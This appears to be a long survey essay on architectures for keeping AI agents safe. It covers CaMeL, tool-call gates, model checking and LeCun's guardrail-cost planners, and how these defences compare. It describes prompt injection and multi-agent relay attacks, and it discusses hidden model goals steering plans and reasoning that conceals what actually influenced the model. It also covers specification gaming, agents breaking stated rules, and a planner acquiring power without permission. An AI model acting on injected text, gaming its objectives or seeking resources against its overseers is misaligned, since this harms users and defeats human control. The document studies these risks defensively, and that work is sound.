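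Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, doubt that any single guard could be enough for agents built on language models. They argue that shielding requires known safety-relevant dynamics, and that the environments of these agents do not meet that condition. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. A filter can check the plan against the rules about rest periods before the robot sets off. Detecting that a room is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and the safety of the robot's motion can be checked only while it is moving. A guard that sees only the plan lacks the facts for these later checks, however good its rules are. They therefore propose three separate checks, each with a probability of success that holds if the previous check has succeeded.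 They have not solved the problem of estimating those probabilities from the agent's own runs, which are not independent samples.

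## Programmed loops around language models

The care robot that Bensalem and colleagues describe gets its plan from a language model, a network trained to continue a text. By itself, a language model only returns text. To make an agent out of it, programmers put it inside a loop of ordinary code, which in simplified form runs:

```
1  history = instructions + tool_descriptions + request
2  repeat at most 50 times:
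3      reply = model(history)
4      if reply is a message: show it to the user and stop
5      call = parse(reply)
6      if allowed(call): result = run(call)
7      else: result = "refused"
8      history = history + reply + result
```

Line 1 combines the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. A *tool* is a function that the program can run for the model, such as a web search or a booking system. In line 3 the model reads this text and returns either a message or a proposal such as `cancel_ticket(4417)`. Line 5 turns the proposal into a function call, line 6 checks and runs it, and line 8 adds the result to the text that the model reads in the next round. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes the same cycle. Some agents lack the check in line 6 and run any call that parses.

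Karnofsky's program had a list of actions, a world model and an objective, each on its own line. Here, `model` replaces all three. If this agent predicts results or compares options, it does so inside the network, and the listing doesn't show how. The listing still supports an output exclusion, because only line 6 runs a tool. If no tool deletes files, the agent cannot delete any.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, relies on this to argue that reliability comes mainly from the architecture. In his example, an agent manages the batteries in a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a generative model suggests a cause and a remedy. Other components match the remedy to a permitted tool, check its parameters and test it in a simulation. Only reversible commands with capped parameters, such as a command to reduce power, reach a vehicle. A wrong diagnosis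 could therefore slow down a healthy vehicle, but it could not trigger a command for which the agent has no tool.

### Goals and beliefs in readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a more ambitious claim for this architecture in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a text file of goals, observations and plans. The program feeds the important entries to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. The plan goes into the file and directs what the character does. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day talking to voters.

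Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents avoid several familiar failures. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over instead. The designer of a language agent can write "put the red brick on the blue one" and rely on the model's common sense. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. They say a language agent can tell that keys are only a means of opening chests. People can also read its goals and plans in the file and stop it if they find something dangerous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate of about 10 per cent for the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI, and reach 0.05 per cent and 1.9 per cent in two illustrative calculations.

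The program guarantees that the model receives the sentence "Goal: organise a Valentine's Day party", but not that the reply will serve that goal. In the Liverpool group's agents, written rules lead from goals to plans, so a model checker can prove that a certain intention never arises. In a language agent, a neural network takes the step from goal to plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that we can't interpret this step, but they compare it to the workings of human neurons, which we don't need to interpret to explain people's behaviour by their reasons. That is a fair reason to expect the agent to be predictable most of the time, but it doesn't show that the agent will never take a certain action.

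Hong and colleagues measured how often a model breaks rules it is given as text. They gave an airline's customer-service agent its rules in plain English, for example that it must not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. In 52 per cent of tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o broke at least one of the rules that code could have enforced. With GPT-5 the figure was 20 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but both of these models broke rules that were clearly stated in their input.

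Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a future model that has developed goals of its own and writes party plans that secretly serve those goals. They think this would be very difficult because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, its weights don't change while the agent runs, and a long-term scheme would have to pass through the memory file, where it would not be secret. The first reason no longer applies to ordinary agents, because line 1 gives the model a description of every tool it can use. The argument about memory is stronger, but somebody still has to recognise the scheme when reading the file, and a misleading plan that fits into one reply needs no memory.

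They also discuss evidence from a 2023 study in which hints in the prompt swayed a model's answer, but its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. They reply that language agents would not get biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But line 8 adds emails and web pages to the prompt, and the agent's designer doesn't write those.

The argument still supports the comparison they set out to make, that if people are going to build agents, those with readable plans are easier to oversee than those trained by reward that keep no such record. Kirk-Giannini has since stressed that the claim concerns loss of control over an AI system, not its deliberate misuse.

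### Separating instructions from data

An attacker can put text in an email or on a web page that the model will treat as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named this *prompt injection* after an old problem with databases. Websites used to insert visitors' input directly into database commands, and some of that input ran as part of the command. Databases now accept commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both in the text it reads.

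In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) conclude that training cannot solve the problem. Their theorem states that for any system that decides what counts as a command from the content of the text alone, some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as a command. The proof is only a sketch, and its main step, that an attacker can imitate whatever a content-based rule looks for, is mostly asserted rather than derived. Still, nobody has shown how training could bring the probability to exactly zero.

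*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, rebuilds the two channels outside the model. Their system, CaMeL, extends Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and plans the work but never reads the data. The *quarantined* model reads the data but has no tools.

Suppose the user writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." Before anything opens the notes, the privileged model writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly:

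```
1  notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
2  address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
3  title   = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
4  file    = fetch(title)
5  send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An *interpreter*, a program that executes code line by line, then carries out the plan. In lines 2 and 3 it calls the quarantined model, which returns only a value. If the notes contain "delete all files", the quarantined model may treat it as an instruction, but the plan has no line that deletes files.

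In Willison's original design, a false address in the notes would still have sent the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called *capabilities*, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others depends on theirs. In the example they might be:

| Value | Comes from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | notes folder | user |
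| `address` | notes, through the quarantined model | user |
| `file` | document store | user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient have permission to read the attachment. The interpreter would then send the email if `address` is Bob's, but stop or ask the user if it belongs to a stranger.

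*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first part of the guarantee. A *control-flow plan* is a program that fixes, for every possible result of every tool, which tools run next. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL has this property, and its policies also limit which data may go where. The guarantee is an output exclusion, and like the guarantees proved for masks and shields, it holds for any weights in the quarantined network.

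However, which actions are excluded depends on the plan. If the privileged model misunderstands the request and writes a bad plan, the interpreter will execute it as long as the policies allow each call.

### How well CaMeL works

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel, and a set of attacks hidden in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives the original result, in which CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That is a small loss in tasks solved, but later tests found larger ones. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival design, none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of the published CaMeL code, but it solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching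 on the policies halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it plans in advance. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must document the exact format of every result. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. They left out the policies, so these figures measure only the effect of fixing the plan.

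They also tested attacks on systems of several cooperating agents, with 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up:

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, but that doesn't guarantee it always will. Zero successful attacks in 949 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and other researchers who adapted their attacks to the model under test have had some success against every leading model they tried. CaMeL's results of zero successful attacks are supported by an argument that doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

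The attacks in the middle column succeeded even though every agent kept its guarantee. One agent looked something up and correctly treated the result as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put that result into a request to another agent, which trusted the request because it came from its "user". Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then control-flow integrity in each agent does not ensure control-flow integrity for the whole system. Their remedy has agents exchange data separately from instructions and uses an interpreter to reject any instruction built from a tool's output. The right column shows the results with this remedy.

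CaMeL's guarantee has other limits. Untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the planned branches the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a screen, calls this *branch steering* and found that some of it remained even with additional defences. The quarantined model can also return a false summary, which the agent then delivers to the right person. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison warns that if the system asks for approval too often, users get tired and say yes to everything.

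CaMeL also has no formal proof that its labels catch every flow of information. Garby and colleagues found one gap in how it tracks values inside the plan and another in the ordinary code around the interpreter. They built a small programming language for agents and proved a form of *noninterference* for every program written in it. Roughly, changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public outputs, leaving aside what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. They checked the proof by computer, and it covers the program that actually calls the language model. An agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. The two failures don't refute the theorem, because it covers flows of information and the benchmark counts harmful results.

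### A gate in front of every tool

CaMeL fixes the plan first. Several designs from 2026 leave the model free to decide step by step and put all their trust in line 6 of the loop, the check before the tool runs. Bhattarai and Vu give the cleanest statement of what such a gate can guarantee. Their *Command Gate* has a finite set A of action types, such as `ReadDoc` or `SendEmail`, and an authorisation function

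σ(a, p, c) ∈ {allow, deny}

where a is the action type, p its parameters and c the context, for instance who the user is and which labels the data carry. The model proposes an action, the gate computes σ, and a trusted adapter runs the tool only if the answer is "allow". The theorem says that no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A, or one for which σ returns "deny".

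It rests on these assumptions:

- σ is deterministic, so the same proposal in the same context always gets the same answer.
- σ uses no language model.
- Every route to a tool passes through the gate, a condition called *complete mediation*.
- The programmers have implemented all this correctly.

The proof follows immediately from these assumptions. The theorem is useful, even if it arguably only restates them, because it shows engineers that they can verify a small gate instead of the model. Complete mediation is probably the assumption that fails most easily. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, compare popular toolkits for building agents and find that OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's all leave developers to put the checks in the right places. They propose a separate governing layer that applies the rules to every step.

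Bhattarai and Vu limit their theorem to *authorisation*, meaning what the system has permission to do. The gate will not stop a user who has permission to send emails from sending a harmful one. They propose test targets, including no forbidden calls and less than a 10 per cent loss in task success, but they report no experiment.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the model and the tools in separate processes with a validator between them. Fokou tested the validator by sending harmful calls straight to it, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent completely. It stopped 277 of 280 attacks (98.9 per cent) in its default setting and all of them in its strictest setting. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also inserts harmful calls directly, and reports that its checks lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points. Inserting calls directly is a good way to test a gate, since the result doesn't depend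 on whether the model behaves well. However, PARALLAX's validator is only partly deterministic. Fixed rules decide most cases, but classifiers and a language model handle the difficult ones, and the Command Gate theorem gives no guarantee for those.

SecureClaw, which also keeps the step-by-step loop, solved 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison. It let a few attacks through, while CaMeL let through none.

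Hong and colleagues asked how many of the rules that people want agents to follow a gate could enforce at all. They took the policies of an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks. Before `cancel_ticket` runs, for instance, the code compares the ticket's owner with the customer. They then ran the agents with and without the checks:

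| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks solved, no checks | Tasks solved, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The medical agent broke a rule in 62 per cent of tasks in which simulated users tried to talk it into doing so. With the checks on, violations fell to zero everywhere, as they had to, because the study counted only violations that the checks block. More surprisingly, the agents solved more tasks with the checks than without, although the difference for the airline may be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation lets the model try again instead of finishing with a wrong result.

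The 74 per cent comes from three policies, one of which (the medical one) was written by a language model, so it should not be taken as a general rate. The remaining requirements are ones that no simple check can decide, such as whether an agent kept a neutral tone, made something up, asked its questions in the prescribed order or used common sense. One rule forbids the airline agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues show how to make it enforceable by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The gate can guarantee this new rule, but it differs from the original, because a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble" gets nothing.

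### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

For example, an office assistant might work in a company where no employee is allowed to learn what another earns. Its gate lets it look up the average salary of a group only if the group has at least five members. The gate also lets it send email only to employees, and blocks any email that contains an individual salary. The head of a department asks the assistant to tell the team how pay has changed this year.

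| Call | Rule the gate checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `average_salary(team, January)` | at least five members | 5 people, €52,000 |
| `average_salary(team, June)` | at least five members | 6 people, €54,000 |
| `send_email(team, text)` | employees only, no individual salary | sent |

The email gives both averages and welcomes Ms Novak, who joined in March. Nobody else's pay has changed. Everyone on the team can now work out that she earns 6 × 54,000 − 5 × 52,000 = €64,000.

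There was no attacker, and the model did what its user asked. The gate was correct, and the theorem about it is still true, but the policy had no rule about two averages whose groups differ by one person. Enforcing such a rule would require the gate to keep a record of every average it has released, because the January figure may have gone out months earlier. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* observes that enforcement depends on the information available at the checkpoint.

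Checking whole plans helps with part of this. CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to test it against rules in temporal logic before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the language model gets the checker's report and writes a new plan. Because the method assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, it may reject some safe plans. It could find the two salary queries if they were in the same plan and someone had written the rule, but not if they were in two plans a month apart.

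The email itself is harder to control. Bhattarai and Vu's set of action *types* is finite, but `SendEmail` takes text that the model writes, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different hundred-word texts. A gate can check the recipient, the length and the labels on inserted values, but not whether the message misleads someone. *Sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, have a similar problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, sensitive data can still leave in a plausible message. Labels on the data narrow this gap, but they don't help in the salary example, because both averages carry the correct label and employees may read either of them.

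Program code is even more expressive than email. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's principle to agents that work by typing commands to the operating system, using a deterministic gate whose policy came only from the user's request. The gate did not measurably reduce successful attacks. This result applies to the adaptation, not to CaMeL in general. A plausible reason for it is that "run a command" is a single entry on the list of tools but covers nearly everything a computer can do.

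Policies are also often missing or incomplete. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, and 61 per cent gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24 per cent gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks, but 5 of the 25 for specialised agents did. Fokou quotes Microsoft's security testers, who warn that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

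Designers can respond by giving the agent less freedom. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper that Willison (2025) describes, recommends patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The office assistant could send a fixed form with one average and no names instead of a free-text email. That would close this leak, but the department head would have to write the welcome to Ms Novak herself. To keep the free text and still protect the salary, the gate would need a world model to predict, before an email goes out, what six readers will infer from it.

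## Safety terms in a planner's objective

A system needs a world model in its decision loop, and a way to score what the model predicts, to work out what six readers will infer from an email before it is sent. Since 2022, Yann LeCun has promoted a design with both, which he calls *objective-driven AI*. LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to develop his approach. Like Karnofsky's program, his design predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action with the best score. Unlike that program, it also carries out the action. For safety, it relies on *guardrail terms*, the parts of the objective that penalise or forbid unsafe outcomes.

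This planner moves robot arms or steers vehicles, so the exclusion argument can't show that it is harmless. LeCun argues instead that it checks for harm before anything moves, a step he thinks most current agents lack. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous".

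### How the planner works

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of lecture slides, divides the system into a few parts. A perception network turns camera images and other data into a *representation*, a list of numbers that describes the current state of the world. The world model takes a representation and an imagined action and returns a representation of the next state. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs measure danger. An optimiser searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

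In symbols, perception supplies the state s_0, the world model f computes s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t) for each imagined action a_t, and the optimiser chooses the actions that minimise

C(s_T) + w · [G(s_1) + G(s_2) + … + G(s_T)]

where C is the task cost, G the guardrail cost and w a weight that sets how much danger counts against progress. The guardrail applies to every predicted state because a plan can end well and still be dangerous on the way. If a robot carries a pot of hot soup right past a child and puts it on the table, the final state is perfectly safe.

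LeCun notes that this is identical to *model predictive control*, a method engineers have long used. The controller usually carries out only the first part of its plan, observes what happened and plans again. For long tasks, he proposes a hierarchy of planners, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level decides to get to the airport, a lower level decides to take a taxi, and the lowest level controls the traveller's movements.

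LeCun describes such systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished network, such as on examples of requests it should refuse. A fine-tuned model may still comply with such a request if someone words it unusually. The planner evaluates its guardrails for every plan it considers, and the wording of a request doesn't change the function G. LeCun repeated the phrase in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. That August, he made a stronger claim in a LinkedIn post, which TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes. He proposed hardwiring AI systems "so that the only actions they can take" serve the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails.

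His most recent statement is more cautious. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that objective-driven systems should be able to evaluate safety constraints before they act, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He conceded that this would be hard to build but called it an engineering problem. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he has also compared the risk to that of flying. That comparison supports a weaker claim than the one in the LinkedIn post. Engineers make aircraft safe by measuring how often parts fail and adding margins and backups, but this does not guarantee that an aircraft will never crash.

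### Penalties and constraints

LeCun's descriptions don't specify what happens when safety conflicts with the task. In the *World Models* slides, LeCun (2026) describes a planner that accomplishes a task "subject to safety guardrails". Mathematicians use "subject to" to introduce a *hard constraint*, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. But the diagrams in the same slides show guardrail *costs* next to a task cost. If the planner adds these costs together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any danger.

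Suppose the task cost for the soup robot is the number of seconds until the pot is on the table, and the guardrail adds one point for every second the pot is within a metre of the child.

| Plan | Seconds | Guardrail points | Total with w = 5 | Total with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the child | 20 | 3 | 35 | 50 |
| Round the table | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The robot walks past the child when the guardrail's weight is 5 and goes round the table when it is 10. If a chair in the way then makes going round take 90 seconds, the robot walks past the child again, even though the guardrail and its weight haven't changed, because the planner's total is 50 for walking past and 90 for going round.

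Under a hard constraint, the robot would choose the fastest plan from only those with zero guardrail points. It would go round the table even if that took an hour. But sometimes no plan qualifies, so the designers also need a default action. Standing still is a reasonable default in a kitchen but a bad one on a motorway.

A penalty with a large enough weight can work as well as a constraint. Suppose the task cost always lies between 0 and M, and any violation adds at least d guardrail points. If the weight w is greater than M/d, every plan with a violation has a total above M, and every plan without one has a total of M or less. So the planner never picks a plan with a violation, provided that a safe plan exists and the search finds it. For example, if the designers cap the task cost at 300 seconds and count any violation as at least half a point, a weight above 600 is enough.

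But this requires the cost to jump at the boundary, and some search methods work badly with jumps. Gradient-based methods, which LeCun lists among the options, repeatedly adjust the actions in whichever direction lowers the total cost. A guardrail cost that rises smoothly from zero suits them better, but it has no smallest violation d. No finite weight is then guaranteed to be large enough, and the planner may accept a slight violation for a gain in speed.

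The designers also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. LeCun's world model can take an extra input, a *latent variable*, which stands for whatever the system doesn't know. Each value produces a different plausible future, and the planner can minimise either the average cost or the worst. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* gives the example of a driver who slows down before a junction in case another car fails to stop. With invented costs, the choice might look like this:

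| Plan | Cost if the other car stops (98%) | Cost if it doesn't (2%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Slow down | 4 | 9 | 4.1 | 9 |

A planner that minimises the average keeps its speed, and one that minimises the worst case slows down. The second seems better suited to a guardrail, but it considers only the futures that the model can generate. If the model hasn't learned that cars sometimes run stop signs, it won't generate that future, and both planners will keep their speed. If it can generate absurd futures, such as a car leaping over the central barrier, every plan has a terrible worst case and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The shield for the water tank also relied on a list of things the environment might do, but engineers wrote that list by hand and could check it against the plumbing.

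### Why searching finds the predictor's mistakes

Hard constraints and worst-case planning both operate on predicted states, so a forbidden plan can pass the check if the prediction is wrong. This may not be rare even with an accurate predictor, because a planner checks many plans and picks the one that looks best.

Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table while somebody is sitting there, and a hard constraint requires the arm to stay at least 20 cm from the person's hand. The planner considers 1,000 plans. All of them would actually bring the arm to within 12 cm of the hand, so the planner should reject them all. The predictor is right on average, and its errors are independent across plans and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm.

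A single plan passes the check by mistake if its error exceeds 8 cm, or 2.67 standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.0038, about 1 in 260. But the probability that at least one of the thousand passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)^1000 ≈ 0.98

The planner will therefore almost certainly find a plan that violates the constraint but appears to satisfy it. Searching until some plan passes is enough to cause this, even if the planner has no hostile goal.

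The same calculation works for a guardrail cost. Take n plans that are equally risky, with independent normal errors of standard deviation s. The plan that looks safest is the one whose risk the predictor underestimates most, and the average size of that underestimate is

s · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For n = 1,000 the integral is about 3.24. That is roughly what one would guess, because one error in a thousand lies beyond 3.09 standard deviations, so the largest of a thousand should be somewhere near there.

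| Plans compared | Average underestimate for the plan that looks safest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 10,000 | 3.9s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

In the example of the arm, the best-looking plan appears to keep a distance of 12 + 3.24 × 3 ≈ 21.7 cm.

Two of these assumptions are pessimistic. Real plans are not equally risky, so the search also finds plans that are actually safer. If the true risks vary as much as the errors do, the plan that looks safest out of a thousand appears 4.6s below the average risk. Half of that difference is real and half is error. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because similar plans lead to similar mistakes. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the underestimate falls from 3.2s to about 1.0s, since an error shared by all plans doesn't change their ranking.

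The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that errors have the same standard deviation for every plan, but a trained network tends to be less accurate on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose 990 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and ten unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The largest error in a plan's favor will be about 3.2 among the familiar plans and about 7.7 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan. A gradient-based search may do even worse, because instead of sampling plans at random it follows the predicted cost downhill, including into regions where that cost is low only because the model is wrong.

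A planner can exploit errors in its cost function, just as it can exploit errors in its predictions. The robot that flipped over the Lego brick exploited a score as simple as a height measurement. If the cost function is a trained network, nobody has a list of the outcomes it misjudges.

### Margins, second opinions and sensors

The simplest remedy is a margin. If the planner accepts only plans with a predicted distance of at least 30 cm, a bad plan passes only if the prediction overestimates the distance by at least 18 cm, or six standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that any of the thousand bad plans passes is about one in a million. However, the planner also rejects many plans that would safely keep the arm 25 cm away. The estimate also depends on the far end of the error distribution, which engineers can rarely measure, and a network that fails to detect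 the hand at all will be wrong by more than 18 cm.

If the system can estimate how uncertain each prediction is, the designers can add a larger margin to the scores of strange plans. With a margin of three standard deviations, the best-looking familiar plan in the example above scores −3.2 + 3 = −0.2, and the best-looking strange plan scores −7.7 + 15 = 7.3. A lower score means less apparent risk, so the planner now picks the familiar plan. This works only if the system estimates the uncertainty correctly. If it assigns the strange plans a standard deviation of 1 as well, the best-looking one scores −4.7 and the planner picks it instead.

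LeCun wants future systems to make such estimates, but he also wants to use them to guide exploration. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a system that is uncertain about the outcome of an action should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to infants throwing toys off a high chair to see whether everything falls. This is a sensible way to learn, but it gives the system a reason to try the same uncertain actions that a safety margin would make it avoid. A system with both needs a rule about which experiments it may run, and that rule can't rest entirely on predictions that the system has already estimated to be unreliable.

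Another remedy is to add a second predictor. If a plan has to pass two predictors with independent errors, each bad plan in the example passes both with a probability of 0.0038 squared, and the chance that at least one of the thousand gets through falls from 98 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. But two networks that learned from the same videos will probably make many of the same mistakes, and the second network won't catch a bad plan that both misjudge.

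Replanning also helps, because predictions over half a second are usually better than predictions over ten seconds. As the arm gets closer to the hand, the planner has a good chance of detecting its mistake. Replanning fails when the mistake is irreversible, or when the world model is wrong about the hand at every distance.

The most dependable remedy is probably to put an action filter after the planner, using a separate distance sensor to stop the arm at 20 cm plus its braking distance. The search selects plans, but it doesn't influence the sensor's errors unless some plans happen to block the sensor's view. The guarantee then comes from the filter rather than the guardrail term, and it covers only dangers that a simple sensor can measure.

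### What robots have done with learned world models

Robots already plan with learned world models. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no information about actions. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. With this version, robot arms picked up and put down objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The model had received no reward or training for this task. For each job, the planner received a picture of the desired result and searched for actions that would produce it.

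This is good evidence that the central part of LeCun's design works, at least for short tasks on a table. It is little evidence about guardrails, because the planner had to match a picture, not avoid a danger. Another result in the same abstract is more directly relevant to safety around people. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 out of 100 on Epic-Kitchens-100, which tests how well a model predicts what a person in a kitchen will do next, and this was better than any previous system. The score measures how often the right action is among the model's five best guesses. It overstates the problem for a guardrail, which doesn't need to predict whether somebody will reach for a spoon or a fork. Still, a soup robot that must keep a metre away from a child needs some idea of where the child will go.

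Longer plans make prediction harder. LeCun argued in his 2024 slides that language models are unreliable because they produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In his 2026 slides, the world model also runs step by step, with each predicted state becoming the input for the next. Prediction errors can therefore add up over a long plan, as perception errors did for the shields that relied on cameras.

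LeCun has two answers to this. The planner observes the real world again after a few steps, which a language model writing a paragraph does not do. Higher levels of the hierarchy also cover long periods in few steps, but they do so by leaving out detail. A guardrail at the top level can penalise only what that level still represents, and a step such as "take a taxi to the airport" does not represent a cyclist the taxi might hit.

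### A fixed cost on a changing representation

In LeCun's design, training cannot alter the guardrail terms. This prevents one kind of failure, where the system gradually learns to give a danger less weight because ignoring it improves its results. What the terms measure can still change, because their input comes from networks that do learn.

Suppose the seventeenth number in the representation tracks the distance to the nearest person, and the guardrail penalises low values of that number. After more training, the perception network may encode the distance somewhere else. The guardrail would still be the same function, but it would penalise low values of something unrelated. LeCun expects such training, since he recommends in his slides adjusting the world model when a plan doesn't lead to the predicted outcome. Engineers could freeze the perception network or test the guardrail again after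 every update, but safety would then depend on those measures as well as on G staying fixed.

LeCun favours a kind of network called a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It learns a representation of a video that leaves out details it can't predict, such as the motion of individual leaves, and makes its predictions in that representation instead of predicting every pixel. As he tells Manyika, science does the same when it describes a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignores the molecules. But the path of a running child is also hard to predict, and a guardrail can't protect a child whose position the representation has dropped. The latent variable is supposed to cover such cases by generating several possible paths. Whether it does depends on training and can't be determined from the diagram.

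Part of the cost is learned too. In the 2022 version of the design, as Meta AI describes it, a hard-wired *intrinsic cost* measures the agent's immediate "discomfort", which includes damage to itself and violations of built-in rules. A second module, the *critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The planner needs these predictions because it can look only a limited time ahead. If a ten-second plan leaves a pan where it will fall in ten minutes, only the critic's prediction can add the fall to the plan's cost.

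How much has to be learned also depends on what the guardrails cover. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of LeCun's examples, from "Don't run people over" to empathy and subservience to humans. An engineer can write the first as a limit on distance and speed if a trained network locates people. Nobody knows how to write empathy or subservience as a formula.

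### Byrnes's critique and Leventov's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, focused on this gap in 2023. In his 2022 paper, LeCun had suggested in a few sentences what the intrinsic cost might contain. Some suggestions resemble animal drives, such as hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. Others are social, such as pleasure at nearby people's joy or praise.

Byrnes objected that the first group works against human control. If a low battery raises the cost and the planner predicts that people may decline to recharge it, plans that secure a power supply without anyone's permission get a lower cost. He thinks deleting hunger from the list doesn't help much, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell also makes power and resources useful.

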